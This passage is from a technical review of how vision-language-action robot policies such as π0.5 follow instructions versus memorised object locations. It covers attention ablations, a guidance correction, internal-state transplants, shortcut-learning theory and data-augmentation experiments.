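A second measurement agrees with the first. Zhang and colleagues replaced only the object's name in the instruction and measured how much each image token changed. In π0.5, the patches showing the two named objects typically changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the rest of the image. In π0, they changed 0.4 to 0.5 times as much.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

Attention weights show that π0.5 connects a moved object with its name, but not that this connection affects the movement. The instruction can influence the movement by two routes. On the image route, image tokens take in information from the words, so the word "soup" can mark the image patches that show the soup. Action tokens, which represent the upcoming movements, then take in information from the image tokens. On the direct route, action tokens take in information straight from the words, so the instruction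 can trigger a familiar movement without marking anything in the image.

Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time by setting its attention weights to zero throughout the network, while keeping the images and the instruction the same. If the policy doesn't use the object's location, blocking the image route should change nothing. If the direct route pulls the arm towards the old place, blocking it should produce more reaches.

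The experiment used 200 trials per setting on the five LIBERO-Object tasks with swapped objects. Reaches counted only in the tasks where a memorized location couldn't explain them. By this count, the unaltered π0.5 made 29 reaches.

| Route blocked in π0.5 | Reached the moved object | Closed at its training place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
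| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(Completed tasks can outnumber reaches because the strict count leaves out reaches in two of the five tasks.)

Blocking the image route eliminated the reaches, so π0.5 uses the object's location in the image. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the reaches and nearly halved the returns to the training place. The instruction therefore pushes the arm towards the object through the image route and away from it through the direct route.

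On the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. In a larger repeat with the image route blocked, it reached the object in 213 of 250. Either route is nearly enough when the object is where it was in training.

*VLA-Trace* (2026), which also blocks attention inside VLAs, warns that such tests show whether a connection is necessary and that the failures they cause shouldn't be equated with failures in unfamiliar scenes. The warning applies most to the drop from 29 reaches to 0, since a damaged network can fail for many reasons, and less to the rise from 29 to 64, since damage rarely makes a policy better at the task.

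To find out what the direct route carries, Zhang and colleagues gave the action tokens a different instruction from the one the image tokens received. On the alphabet soup task, π0.5 closed its gripper at the soup's training place in 29 of 50 trials when both routes carried the normal instruction. When the action tokens received another object's instruction or none, that fell to 9 trials, and reaches rose from 21 to 41. On the orange juice task, giving the action tokens another object's instruction sent the gripper to that object's training place in 16 of 50 trials, and in all 50 when the image tokens received no instruction. Much of this instruction shortcut therefore runs through the direct route.

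The separation isn't complete. With the direct route blocked, π0.5 still closed its gripper at the training place in 61 of 200 trials. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the image tokens may also carry part of the shortcut, and that the instruction tokens on the direct route have already taken in information from the image. Blocking the direct route didn't help π0, whose gripper went to the training place in 198 of 200 trials and never reached the object. That fits the attention measurements, since π0 has no reliable link between name and object that blocking the route could expose.

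### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

If the two routes pull in opposite directions, a correction could amplify one and subtract the other. Zhang and colleagues compute π0.5's predicted direction $v$ three times at each of the ten steps from noise to a chunk: once normally, once with the main camera's image tokens blocked from the object names in the instruction, and once with the action tokens blocked from the whole instruction. The differences measure what each route contributes:

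$$v_g=v-v_{\text{image route blocked}},\qquad v_d=v-v_{\text{direct route blocked}}$$

The subscript $g$ stands for grounding, which means finding the named object in the image and letting its location guide the movement, and $d$ stands for direct. The corrected step is

$$\tilde v=v+a\,v_g-b\,v_d$$

Setting $a$ and $b$ to zero gives back the original policy. With $b=1$, the definition of $v_d$ turns the formula into

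$$\tilde v=v_{\text{direct route blocked}}+a\,v_g$$

which is the prediction without the direct route, plus an extra push from the image route.

An invented example in one dimension shows the effect. Let positive numbers point towards the object's new position and negative numbers towards its training place. Suppose $v=-0.6$, so the arm is heading for the old place, with $v_g=0.2$ and $v_d=-0.7$. Blocking the direct route alone would give $-0.6+0.7=0.1$, which barely points to the object. With $a=5$ and $b=1$, the values that Zhang and colleagues used, the result is

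$$\tilde v=-0.6+5(0.2)-1(-0.7)=1.1$$

and the arm turns to the object.

The correction needs no retraining and no information about where the object is. It changes the hand's motion but not the gripper's opening and closing, and it raises the time to compute a chunk from about 0.16 to 0.25 seconds. Across all ten LIBERO-Object tasks with swapped objects, it raised π0.5's reach rate from 22.0% to 52.6% and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. On standard LIBERO, success fell from 96.7% to 95.2%.

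Zhang and colleagues chose the two weights partly on trials that also appear in this evaluation. In the trials that shared neither a task nor a starting state with the tuning, reach rose from 18.2% to 42.5%, so the overlap doesn't account for the gain. The researchers also tested each half of the correction separately, in 200 trials per setting.

| Setting | $a$ | $b$ | Reached | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
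| Original π0.5 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 33 |
| Image-route effect removed | −1 | 0 | 23 | 22 |
| Direct-route effect removed | 0 | 1 | 75 | 58 |
| Image-route effect amplified | 5 | 0 | 89 | 52 |
| Full correction | 5 | 1 | 105 | 84 |

The gain came from five of the ten objects: the soup, butter, milk, chocolate pudding and orange juice. With the correction, π0.5 reached the milk in 46 of 50 trials, up from 0. It already reached the cream cheese every time without the correction. Even with the correction, it never reached the BBQ sauce, ketchup or salad dressing, and it reached the tomato sauce once in 50 trials.

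Zhang and colleagues found that the BBQ sauce's name directed no more attention to the sauce than other objects' names did, and that $v_g$ didn't reliably point towards it, so the correction had no useful signal to amplify. A retrained version of π0.5 from *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* reached the sauce in 98% of trials, so the task was feasible. The correction also hardly helped π0, which reached the object in 6 of 500 trials instead of none.

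For many other objects, the signal points the right way but is too weak. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects in LIBERO-Goal by more than 30 cm, the correction raised the reach rate from 24% to 50%. Replacing $v_g$ with a push in the object's true direction raised it to 81%. Grasping was less of an obstacle. In LIBERO-Object trials where the gripper reached the swapped object, the robot completed the task 78% of the time with the correction and 75% without it, so π0.5 could often use its skills in places it didn't go on its own.

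The guidance method from Fang, Feng and colleagues amplifies the effect of the whole instruction, which combines the two routes. In the invented example, if the routes' effects simply add, the whole instruction contributes $0.2-0.7=-0.5$. Amplifying that by half, as the method does for π0.5, gives $-0.6-0.25=-0.85$, so the arm heads even more strongly toward the old place.

This happened with the alphabet soup in the actual tests. Whole-instruction guidance cut π0.5's reaches from 21 to 5 in 50 trials, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been during training. With the orange juice, however, the same guidance raised reaches from 14 to 47. Across the Object, Goal and Spatial suites with moved objects, it lowered average reach slightly, from 62.6% to 61.1%, while the separated correction raised it to 76.5%. On LIBERO-CF, where the request changes but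 the scene doesn't, the two methods completed 17.9% and 18.2% of the tasks, compared with 12.3% for the original policy.

### Replacing the network's internal state

Other experiments transplant whole internal states from one task to another. For each new chunk of actions, π0.5 first processes the images and the instruction and stores the result in a cache that the action tokens draw on. Chen, Hou and colleagues studied this cache in 45 LIBERO-Goal trials where an altered instruction led the robot to perform a different demonstrated task. They compared the cache from each altered instruction with caches for the suite's ten original instructions, computed from the same scene. In 34 of the 45 trials, the most similar cache belonged to the task that the robot then performed. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 trials.

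Similarity doesn't show that the cache determines the action, so they also swapped caches while the robot was moving. They used all 50 pairs of LIBERO-Object tasks in which the second task's object was present in the first task's scene, with four trials per pair. Every time the policy computed a new chunk, they replaced its cache with one from the second task. The gripper ended nearer the second task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of the 200 controls. GR00T N1.7 has no such cache, so they replaced the image and language features that its action network uses, and the gripper ended nearer the second task's object in 121 of 200 trials.

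These swaps show that the stored state can redirect the arm, but the method is crude. The replacement came from the first frame of the other task and never changed, so the policy could no longer see the current scene. Neither model completed the other task in any trial. Because the cache contains both the other task's image and its instruction, the swaps also don't show which of them redirected the arm. A separate test on recorded frames from a physical robot suggests that the instruction did. Swapping only the instruction part of the cache redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, compared with about a fifth for swapping only the image part.

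π0.5 responded to the swap in all four trials for 25 of the 50 pairs and in none for 21. Object placement may explain some of this split. Across LIBERO-Object's tasks, the requested object stands in one of only two places, so the two tasks in a pair often share a place. A cache that encodes a memorized place would then still send the arm to the original object, and the swap would seem to have no effect.

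Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, made a similar transplant later in the computation. They recorded the states of π0.5's action tokens during one task and inserted them at every time step while the robot was given another. They checked whether each movement was closer to the recorded task's or the current one's, leaving out near ties. In 1,968 trials, the movement was closer to the recorded task's in 99.6% of these comparisons. The figure was 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. The SmolVLA figure averages 78.6% for insertions into the part that produces movements and 25.6% for those into the vision-language part.

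Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy is brittle because it stores movements tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace, but their experiment supports only a weaker conclusion. The part of π0.5 that produces movements has 18 layers, and the insertion overwrote the last two. By then the movement is probably almost fully computed, so inserting those states would reproduce it regardless of the new scene, however the policy originally produced it.

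In their test on a physical arm, they moved an object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. With the inserted states, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials. Without them, the same policy moved the arm to the object's new position. The unaltered policy was therefore not tied to fixed coordinates, at least over that distance.

A more selective edit is better evidence about how the policy chooses its goal. When Grant and colleagues changed only the vision-language part's states at the positions of the instruction, four of the five VLAs they tested could again select the right task without an instruction. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part. Random edits and edits taken from the wrong task did not restore task selection.

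### The instruction is present but doesn't control the arm

A policy could go to the wrong object because fine-tuning has erased the requested object's name from its internal state. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on four policies: π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two models that also learn to predict future images. When they asked for a different visible object in LIBERO-Object scenes, the arm went for the scene's original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested object in 0.5% to 13.0%.

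They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes weighted sums of a network's internal numbers, to identify the requested object from the instruction tokens of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probe was almost perfectly accurate both before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not erase the object's identity from these tokens. The result shows little else, because the instruction names the object and the probe only has to recover that word. It doesn't show that the policy represents the object's location.

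Grant and colleagues found the same gap between what the network encodes and what the robot does. Their probes distinguished kinds of instructions with over 99% accuracy in all five VLAs. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

Fine-tuning does change how the network organizes the information. Jiang, Cao and colleagues broke the instruction tokens' states into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation depended on the scene and how much on the requested object. If $R^2_{ST}$ is the share of variation that scene and target explain together, and $R^2_S$ and $R^2_T$ are the shares that each explains alone, then the unique contributions are

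$$U_{\text{scene}}=R^2_{ST}-R^2_T,\qquad U_{\text{target}}=R^2_{ST}-R^2_S$$

For example, if scene and target together explain 90% of a component and the target alone explains 30%, the scene's unique contribution is 60%. After fine-tuning, the scene's contribution rose and the target's fell in all 12 components, at every layer analysed from the second onwards. The researchers note that this fits the policies' preference for the original target but doesn't establish what causes it.

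The finding seems to conflict with that of Zhang and colleagues, who found that a changed request usually sent π0.5 to the place where the requested object stood in training, not to the scene's usual target. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because LIBERO-Object has only two training places. The usual target often stands exactly where the requested object stood in its own task, so both shortcuts lead to the same place. Zhang and colleagues used only scenes in which the two places differ, so their result is better evidence of which shortcut π0.5 follows.

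Jiang, Cao and colleagues also show that π0.5's attention stayed on the tomato sauce when the instruction changed to the BBQ sauce. This single example involves the object whose name did not draw particular attention to it in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Across the five scenes in those tests, the name of a newly requested object directed 4.5 times the average attention to that object.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues finally estimated how much the instruction contributes to the movement. For each input token $j$, they added up the vectors that attention passes from it to an action token, across all layers, to get a total $e_j$. The token's share is

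$$s_j=\frac{\lVert e_j\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert e_k\rVert}$$

On LIBERO, the instruction's share was about 26% to 28% in π0.5 and 19% to 23% in GR00T N1.7, which they describe as relatively weak. The measure counts whatever the words contribute through the image tokens toward the image's share, and it captures the size of a contribution but not its direction. A small direct share can't be the whole problem in π0.5, because the model reached moved objects more often when Zhang and colleagues removed that share entirely.

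## Why the training data do not settle what is learned

The direct route from the instruction to the arm causes π0.5 to make errors when an object moves, but it fits LIBERO's demonstrations well because the object was always near the same place in them. Imitation learning only compares a policy's movements with the recorded ones, so two policies that produce the same movements on every recording get the same training score. Several groups have worked out when demonstrations fail to distinguish between such policies.

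### How pooling datasets links unrelated things

VLAs usually pretrain on datasets that many laboratories recorded separately. Suppose one laboratory films from the left and records only carrot tasks, while another films from the right and records only cup tasks. The camera's position never changes within either laboratory, so it can't help predict the task there, but in the pooled data it perfectly predicts whether the task involves a carrot or a cup.

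Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, built a theory on this effect. They divide the factors that determine an observation into those the correct movement depends on, $M$, such as the instruction and the object's position, and those it does not, $N$, such as the viewpoint and the background. A policy takes a shortcut if its movement also depends on $N$, which can help in training only if $M$ and $N$ are statistically linked there.

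To measure the link, they use entropy $H$, the uncertainty about a factor in bits. A factor with one possible value has 0 bits, one with two equally likely values has 1 bit, and one with eight has 3 bits. The mutual information $I(M;N)$ is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other, and the normalized version runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (each determines the other):

$$\bar I=\frac{2\,I(M;N)}{H(M)+H(N)}$$

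The theory assumes that $M$ and $N$ are independent inside each dataset and that two datasets contribute equally to the pool. The first proposition covers datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common. Knowing the viewpoint then reveals which dataset a recording comes from, which is worth exactly 1 bit, and nothing more. Pooling also adds 1 bit to the entropy of each factor, so $H(M)=\tfrac12[H(M_1)+H(M_2)]+1$, and likewise for $N$. Substituting gives

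$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4},\qquad C=H(M_1)+H(M_2)+H(N_1)+H(N_2)$$

where the subscripts refer to the two datasets. $C$ is the total variety inside them.

| Equally likely values of each factor, per dataset | $C$ | $\bar I$ | Tasks still possible once the viewpoint is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.25 | 8 |

The viewpoint provides 1 bit of information in every row. Variety helps because more tasks remain possible once the viewpoint is known. With eight tasks per dataset, the viewpoint narrows sixteen tasks to eight, and the policy has to use the instruction to choose among them.

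This also shows a weakness in the measure. With eight viewpoints but only one task per dataset, $C$ is 6 and $\bar I$ falls to 0.4, yet the viewpoint still determines the task completely. Wider viewpoint ranges reduced shortcuts in experiments by Xing and colleagues, so they must help in a way the formula doesn't capture.

The same calculation extends to $K$ separate datasets of equal size, where the viewpoint provides $\log_2 K$ bits of information. With eight values per factor in each dataset, $\bar I$ rises from 0.25 for two datasets to 0.61 for 27, so adding more separate datasets strengthens the link.

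### When datasets overlap

If two laboratories share some tasks or viewpoints, those no longer identify the laboratory. Let $L$ be the total probability that the two datasets assign to shared values, added up over both factors, so that it runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 4 (everything shared). The second proposition is

$$\bar I\le\frac{4-L}{C+4-L}$$

Suppose two datasets each have two equally likely tasks and two equally likely viewpoints, and they share one task and one viewpoint. Then $C=4$ and $L=2$, so the bound is 0.33. The exact value is 0.17, compared with 0.5 if the datasets shared no tasks or viewpoints.

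The bound doesn't hold as generally as the paper states. The proof sets the contribution of shared values to zero, which is correct if each shared value is equally common in both datasets. Suppose instead that both datasets contain the same two tasks and the same two viewpoints, but the first uses one task and one viewpoint 90% of the time each, and the second uses them 10% of the time each. The bound is 0 because all tasks and viewpoints are shared, but the true value is 0.32. Laboratories would therefore also need to use the shared tasks and viewpoints in similar proportions.

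Xing and colleagues show that the assumption of independence inside each dataset also fails in places. In one dataset, the scene and the task change together. In another, people moving in the background happened to change the view when the task changed. Such a dataset acts like several smaller ones, which makes the link stronger than the formula predicts.

### How narrow and separate the datasets are

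Open X-Embodiment is a public collection of more than a million robot recordings. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its datasets, a selection that developers have used in training OpenVLA and π0. They took the first image of each recording, because later frames change little, and converted it to a list of numbers $x$ with pretrained image networks. For two randomly chosen images $x$ and $x'$ from a dataset, they define its diversity as

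$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-20\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}\right]}$$

A dataset of identical images scores 1. Every robot dataset scored far below collections of web photographs such as ImageNet. Even DROID, a recent dataset designed to have varied scenes, scored several orders of magnitude lower. But the exponential in the score exaggerates these gaps. If every pair of images had a squared distance of 0.1, the score would be about 7, and at 0.5 it would be about 22,000.

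Most of the datasets contain fewer than ten distinct tasks. Of the 182,158 tasks in total, only 165 occur in more than one dataset, and only 3.7% of the pairs of datasets share any. Tasks are counted by instruction, so two wordings of one task probably count as two. Instructions from different datasets are still more alike than captions from different photograph collections, because many laboratories record the same skills, such as picking up an object and placing it somewhere.

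Images from different robot datasets form separate clusters, whereas images from different photograph collections mix. The distances between robot datasets give a more mixed result. Robot scenes are mostly indoor tabletops, so no two datasets lie very far apart, but few lie very close together. Xing and colleagues couldn't measure how much the objects' positions vary, the factor that matters most for whether a policy learns to find objects.

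### When either cue is enough

LIBERO has a single source, but its tasks behave like tiny separate datasets, because the scene usually identifies the task. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, calculated how much a policy would lose by never reading the instruction. Let $A$ be the movement, $S$ the image and $\ell$ the instruction. The lowest training loss a policy can reach is the uncertainty about the movement given its inputs, so the loss from ignoring the instruction is

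$$H(A\mid S)-H(A\mid S,\ell)=I(A;\ell\mid S)\le H(\ell\mid S)$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. To estimate it, they trained a classifier to guess the instruction from a single frame. The estimate was about $1.6\times10^{-9}$ on LIBERO's ten Object tasks, so a policy that ignored language could fit those demonstrations almost perfectly. On their own dataset, with 75 instructions and varied layouts, the estimate was 0.072, still far below the value of more than 4 expected if frames revealed nothing about the instruction. The classifier saw frames from anywhere in a demonstration, and many presumably showed the hand already close to its target.

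The theory fits OpenVLA-OFT's performance without instructions, which collapsed only in the Goal suite, where the scene doesn't identify the task. *LangForce* (2026) reports that on 24 simulated tabletop tasks whose test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, a policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

Chen, Hou and colleagues make the complementary argument about a policy that reads the instruction but doesn't look for the object. They call the set of motions demonstrated for an instruction its conditional action support. This set is narrow in LIBERO. For each instruction in the Spatial suite, the bowl is always on the same side, so the hand starts by moving to that side. Recording more demonstrations of this kind adds no new motions.

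They compare a grounded policy, which finds the named object in the image and moves to it, with a lookup policy, which finds the most similar demonstrated instruction, $k(\ell)$, and produces the motions that went with it. The training rule of π0.5 shows why both can fit. Flow matching blends a demonstrated movement $a$ with random noise $a_0$,

$$a_t=(1-t)\,a_0+t\,a$$

and trains the network to predict the direction $a-a_0$ from the blend. Because the penalty is the squared error, the best possible prediction is the average direction given everything the network receives:

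$$v^*=\mathbb{E}[a-a_0\mid a_t,t,s,\ell]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a\mid a_t,t,s,\ell]-a_t}{1-t}$$

where $s$ is the observation. The second step follows from solving the blend for $a_0$. The scene therefore affects the answer only through the expected movement. If the instruction alone determines that movement, replacing $s$ and $\ell$ with $k(\ell)$ changes nothing. Say the demonstrated movement is always 10 cm and the blend halfway through is 2 cm. The best prediction is $(10-2)/0.5=16$, wherever the object now stands.

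In practice, the instruction does not quite determine the movement, because LIBERO shifts its objects slightly between demonstrations. A pure lookup would ignore those shifts, which would slightly increase its training error. A policy can avoid this error without identifying the object by name if it goes to the usual place and adjusts to whatever is nearby. The object there is always the requested one in the demonstrations, so this policy fits them as well as the grounded policy does. π0.5 behaved this way when it picked up a displaced substitute instead of the requested object.

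Demonstrations can distinguish these policies only if they pair one instruction with several scenes that require different motions. The scenes must also look different, or nothing in the policy's input would indicate which motion to use.

### Causal confusion and underspecification

Researchers knew about related problems before VLAs existed. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a network that learns to drive from recordings of a person driving. If the camera image includes the dashboard, the network can learn to brake when the brake light is on. This fits the recordings, because the light comes on whenever the driver brakes. On the road, the light is off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't stop for pedestrians. A network trained on images without the dashboard drives well.

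Giving a policy more information can make it worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving study in which a network that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out human driving better than one without it. But when the networks drove, the one that received the path covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

A robot arm's position readings are like the brake light, because they partly result from earlier movements. The same is true of a picture of the hand halfway to the bowl, which reveals the task only because the person steering had already chosen it. An object that isn't part of the task can mislead the robot in a similar way. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a cup that always stands next to a bowl in the demonstrations, so the robot learns to find the cup by looking at the bowl.

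The instruction shortcut is a different kind of error because the instruction and the object's position both caused the demonstrator's movement. The policy relies on the instruction and neglects the position, which hardly varied in the demonstrations.

De Haan and colleagues propose finding the true causes by intervening. If somebody switched the brake light on and off, the driver's behaviour wouldn't change, which would rule the light out as a cause. The equivalent in robotics is to move the bottle and record what the person steering the robot does next. They prove that, under mild assumptions, predicting the expert's response to such interventions requires knowing the true causes.

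D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the more general problem, calling a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind. One of their examples is an epidemic in which infections initially grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate per day and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 both when $\beta=1.2$ and $D=1$ and when $\beta=0.25$ and $D=20$. Early case counts can't distinguish the two, but in the standard model the first epidemic peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected at once and the second with 48%.

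They separate this from cases where the misleading cue improves the held-out score, as when a skin-cancer classifier uses the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The car's recent path is a cue of this kind, because it improved the predictions. LIBERO's moved bottle is closer to the epidemic example, because neither the grounded policy nor its rival loses anything on the standard test.

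If the data favour a bad cue, every training run should end up with the same fault, but if they leave the choice of cue open, runs that differ only in their random starting point should behave differently on new cases. D'Amour and colleagues found signs of such differences in every application they tested, including image recognition and medical prediction.

The robot results are mixed on this point. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT followed the scene and π0 followed the instruction. This suggests that the training data allowed either behavior, but the models also differ in design and pretraining, which could explain the result. Five policies never reached a swapped object, though some of them should have if training were equally likely to produce any of several equally good solutions.

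### Why training might choose the shortcut

The propositions and the flow-matching argument show that a shortcut policy can fit the demonstrations, but not that training will produce one, since the grounded policy fits them too.

The explanation Xing and colleagues suggest is that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and that a cue that differs widely between datasets has more influence on early training. They illustrate the second point with a linear model that predicts a movement $y$ from two factors, $M$ and $N$, as $\omega_M M+\omega_N N+b$. If both weights start at zero, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to the covariance between its factor and $y$. If the datasets are ten times further apart in $N$, that covariance is ten times larger, and so is the first change to $\omega_N$.

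Carrying the example to the end of training makes the effect clearer. Let the task be $M=\pm1$, let the viewpoint be $N=\pm10$ with the same sign, and let the correct movement be $y=M$. Training from zero ends at the weights $1/101$ and $10/101$, which reproduce every demonstration exactly. In a test with $M=1$ and $N=-10$, the prediction is

$$\frac{1-100}{101}\approx-0.98$$

when the correct movement is $+1$. The model follows the viewpoint almost completely. In Open X-Embodiment, images differ more between datasets than instructions do, which on this account is why policies rely on the scene and neglect the words.

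The argument is suggestive at best for a VLA. Its result depends on the scale of the inputs, and a deep network rescales its inputs as it learns. Even in the linear model, a few demonstrations that break the pairing would leave $\omega_M=1$ and $\omega_N=0$ as the only exact solution, and long enough training would reach it. The argument also predicts reliance on images, so it doesn't explain why the π models mostly followed the instruction to the wrong place on LIBERO.

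*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to how training starts. The vision-language part of a VLA is pretrained, but the part that produces movements usually starts from random weights. Each demonstration pairs hundreds of images with a single instruction, so the movement part learns to predict movements from images, and its early errors then damage the pretrained part. But the ratio of images to instructions can't be the whole cause. If every scene came with many possible tasks, each demonstration would still have only one instruction, but the policy would have to read it to know which task to do.

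*From Shortcut to Induction Head* proves that variety in the training data can decide what a network learns, though in a much simpler system than a robot policy. It analyses a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, that has to copy whatever item followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. The network can learn that rule, or it can memorize the position where the answer usually appears. Training finds the rule if the sequences are varied enough and the memorized position if they aren't. Memorizing the position resembles a robot policy returning to where an object was during training, but the proof covers only this copying task, and a VLA begins with billions of pretrained weights.

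## Experiments that change the training data

If narrow demonstrations cause these failures, changing the demonstrations while keeping the model the same should change how often a policy fails. Some groups have tested this by building a misleading pattern into the training data to see whether policies would pick it up, and others by adding demonstrations that contradict an existing pattern.

### A camera angle that predicts the task

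Xing and colleagues used the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks to build training data that linked camera angle to the bowl's starting position. They removed the second bowl from each scene, so the tasks differed only in where the bowl started and in the matching instruction. They divided the tasks into two groups and filmed each group from its own range of camera angles. They made 200 demonstrations per task by filming each of 50 recorded movements from four random angles. At test time, they filmed one group's tasks from the other group's angles. A policy that relied on camera angle would then reach for a spot where no bowl stood.

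Besides the success rate, they scored how much each policy relied on the shortcut. A person watched each trial and scored it 1 if the arm did the task associated with the camera angle, 0 if it attempted the instructed task, whether or not it succeeded, and 0.5 if the behaviour was unclear or fell between the two.

Xing and colleagues tested a diffusion policy with no language input, MiniVLA (a VLA with under 1 billion parameters), and π0, which they fine-tuned from its pretrained weights. When the two ranges of camera angles were narrow and far apart, all three models relied on the camera angle and never succeeded, despite π0's large-scale robot pretraining. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together gave every model some success. The shortcut score fell first, and at one stage the arm attempted the right task but couldn't yet complete it. Adding bowl positions to each group also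 helped MiniVLA and π0 but not the diffusion policy. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the diffusion policy's lack of an instruction, although with a single bowl in the scene the image alone should have been enough.

The camera angles were chosen to find the region where behaviour changes, so the results show that variety can remove a shortcut, but not how much variety a real dataset needs.

Adding variety to the training data can also lower success. In a further test with MiniVLA, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own viewpoint, and success in the recombined scenes fell to zero. This fits their theory, because each viewpoint then identified a single task, whereas each of the original two had only narrowed the ten tasks to five.

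### Two bags and two cameras

A physical version of the experiment used an AgileX PIPER arm and two cameras. The left camera filmed 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, and the right camera filmed 20 demonstrations of putting a snack bag on it. Both bags were on the table every time. After fine-tuning on these recordings, π0 tended to pick the bag that had been paired with the camera in training. Xing and colleagues then tried two fixes, and the table shows the results when each instruction was given with the camera that had filmed the other task.

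| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial images from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The new demonstrations never showed the snack bag through the left camera, but adding the third object gave each camera two possible tasks, so the policy had to use the instruction to tell them apart. The artificial images came from ZeroNVS, a model that redraws a scene from a new viewpoint. They helped without adding any new movements, which suggests that the extra demonstrations weren't the only reason the third object helped. Each rate is probably based on 20 trials, so the gap between the two repairs could be due to chance.

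In another test, they filmed a banana only with the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon only with the right camera and no cloth. To break the link between each object and its scene, they cut the object out of each image, filled in the background, and pasted the other object in the same spot, so the recorded reach was still correct. They also put the original object back elsewhere as a distractor. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the physical arm and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

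The same thing appears to happen with pooled datasets that nobody designed to mislead. Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of its datasets. All three consistently reached for a Coke can, a task found only in a different dataset. Xing and colleagues say they haven't identified which cues set off the wrong task in policies trained on so much data.

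*The Moving Eye* (2026) reports that adding more fixed camera positions to the training data did not make policies work with new camera poses and object arrangements, but mixing fixed views with footage from a continuously moving camera did. Every kind of policy in the study benefited from the mix, including π0 and GR00T.

### Mirrored scenes under the same instruction

Breaking the link between camera and task doesn't remove the instruction shortcut, because in LIBERO the instruction also predicts where the object is. In *CaPtain* (2026), researchers trained models to control robots by writing code. Models fine-tuned mostly on LIBERO's official starting states, where an object's position varies by a standard deviation of about 1.4 cm, gave the same probability to their predicted object coordinates even when the researchers replaced the image. After the researchers raised the spread to 15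 cm, mixed all the task suites, and varied lighting, camera and materials, the models located objects in the current image. Because the researchers made these changes together, the improvement can't be attributed to the wider spread alone.

Chen, Hou and colleagues isolated the change more carefully in what they call equivariant counterfactual training. They mirrored the objects' positions in a LIBERO demonstration across the table and mirrored the hand's path to match. The robot itself stayed where it was, so the arm reached the mirrored points in a different posture. They therefore replayed the new path in the simulator and kept the run only if the task succeeded. The instruction stayed the same, so "pick up the alphabet soup" now came with soup in different places and with different correct movements.

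The method also changes the order in which training uses the demonstrations. Ordinary training draws them at random. Here each update contains an original and its counterpart, and the loss is the sum of the two:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[L(s,\ell,a)+L(s',\ell,a')\right]$$

$L$ is the usual imitation loss, $\ell$ is the shared instruction, $s$ and $a$ are the original scene and movement, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the altered ones. A policy that produced one fixed movement per instruction would get at least one example in every pair wrong.

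The table shows π0.5's success rates on LIBERO-PRO's scenes with swapped objects, averaged over three training runs. All versions had the same number of training steps and examples per step, and all kept the language part of the network frozen.

| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7% | 38.3% | 41.3% | 12.7% | 36% |
| With altered scenes, drawn at random | 72.1% | 71.1% | 51.8% | 29.5% | 56% |
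| With altered scenes, trained in pairs | 74.4% | 70.8% | 55.5% | 34.7% | 59% |

Success in the standard scenes stayed above 92% throughout. Nearly all of the gain came from the new scenes, and pairing added less than 3 points. When the request changed instead of the layout, average success rose from 21% to 30% with random drawing and to 28% with pairs.

The gain would mean little if the altered scenes matched the test scenes, so Chen, Hou and colleagues measured the average distance between the objects' positions in each test scene and in the nearest altered scene for the same task. The distance was always at least 6.4 cm, and it was usually larger than the distance to the nearest original demonstration.

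In a repeat of the 381 trials in which a person had labelled what π0.5 did, the retrained policy met the changed requirement in 47.5%, up from 26.5%, and its share of familiar behaviour fell from 69% to 47%. The earlier policy had undergone full fine-tuning, including the language part, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new data. GR00T N1.7 also improved after training on the altered scenes, from an average of 0.9% on swapped objects to 19.7%, although each baseline copy had trained on only one suite and the improved one on all four.

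### What the altered scenes failed to teach

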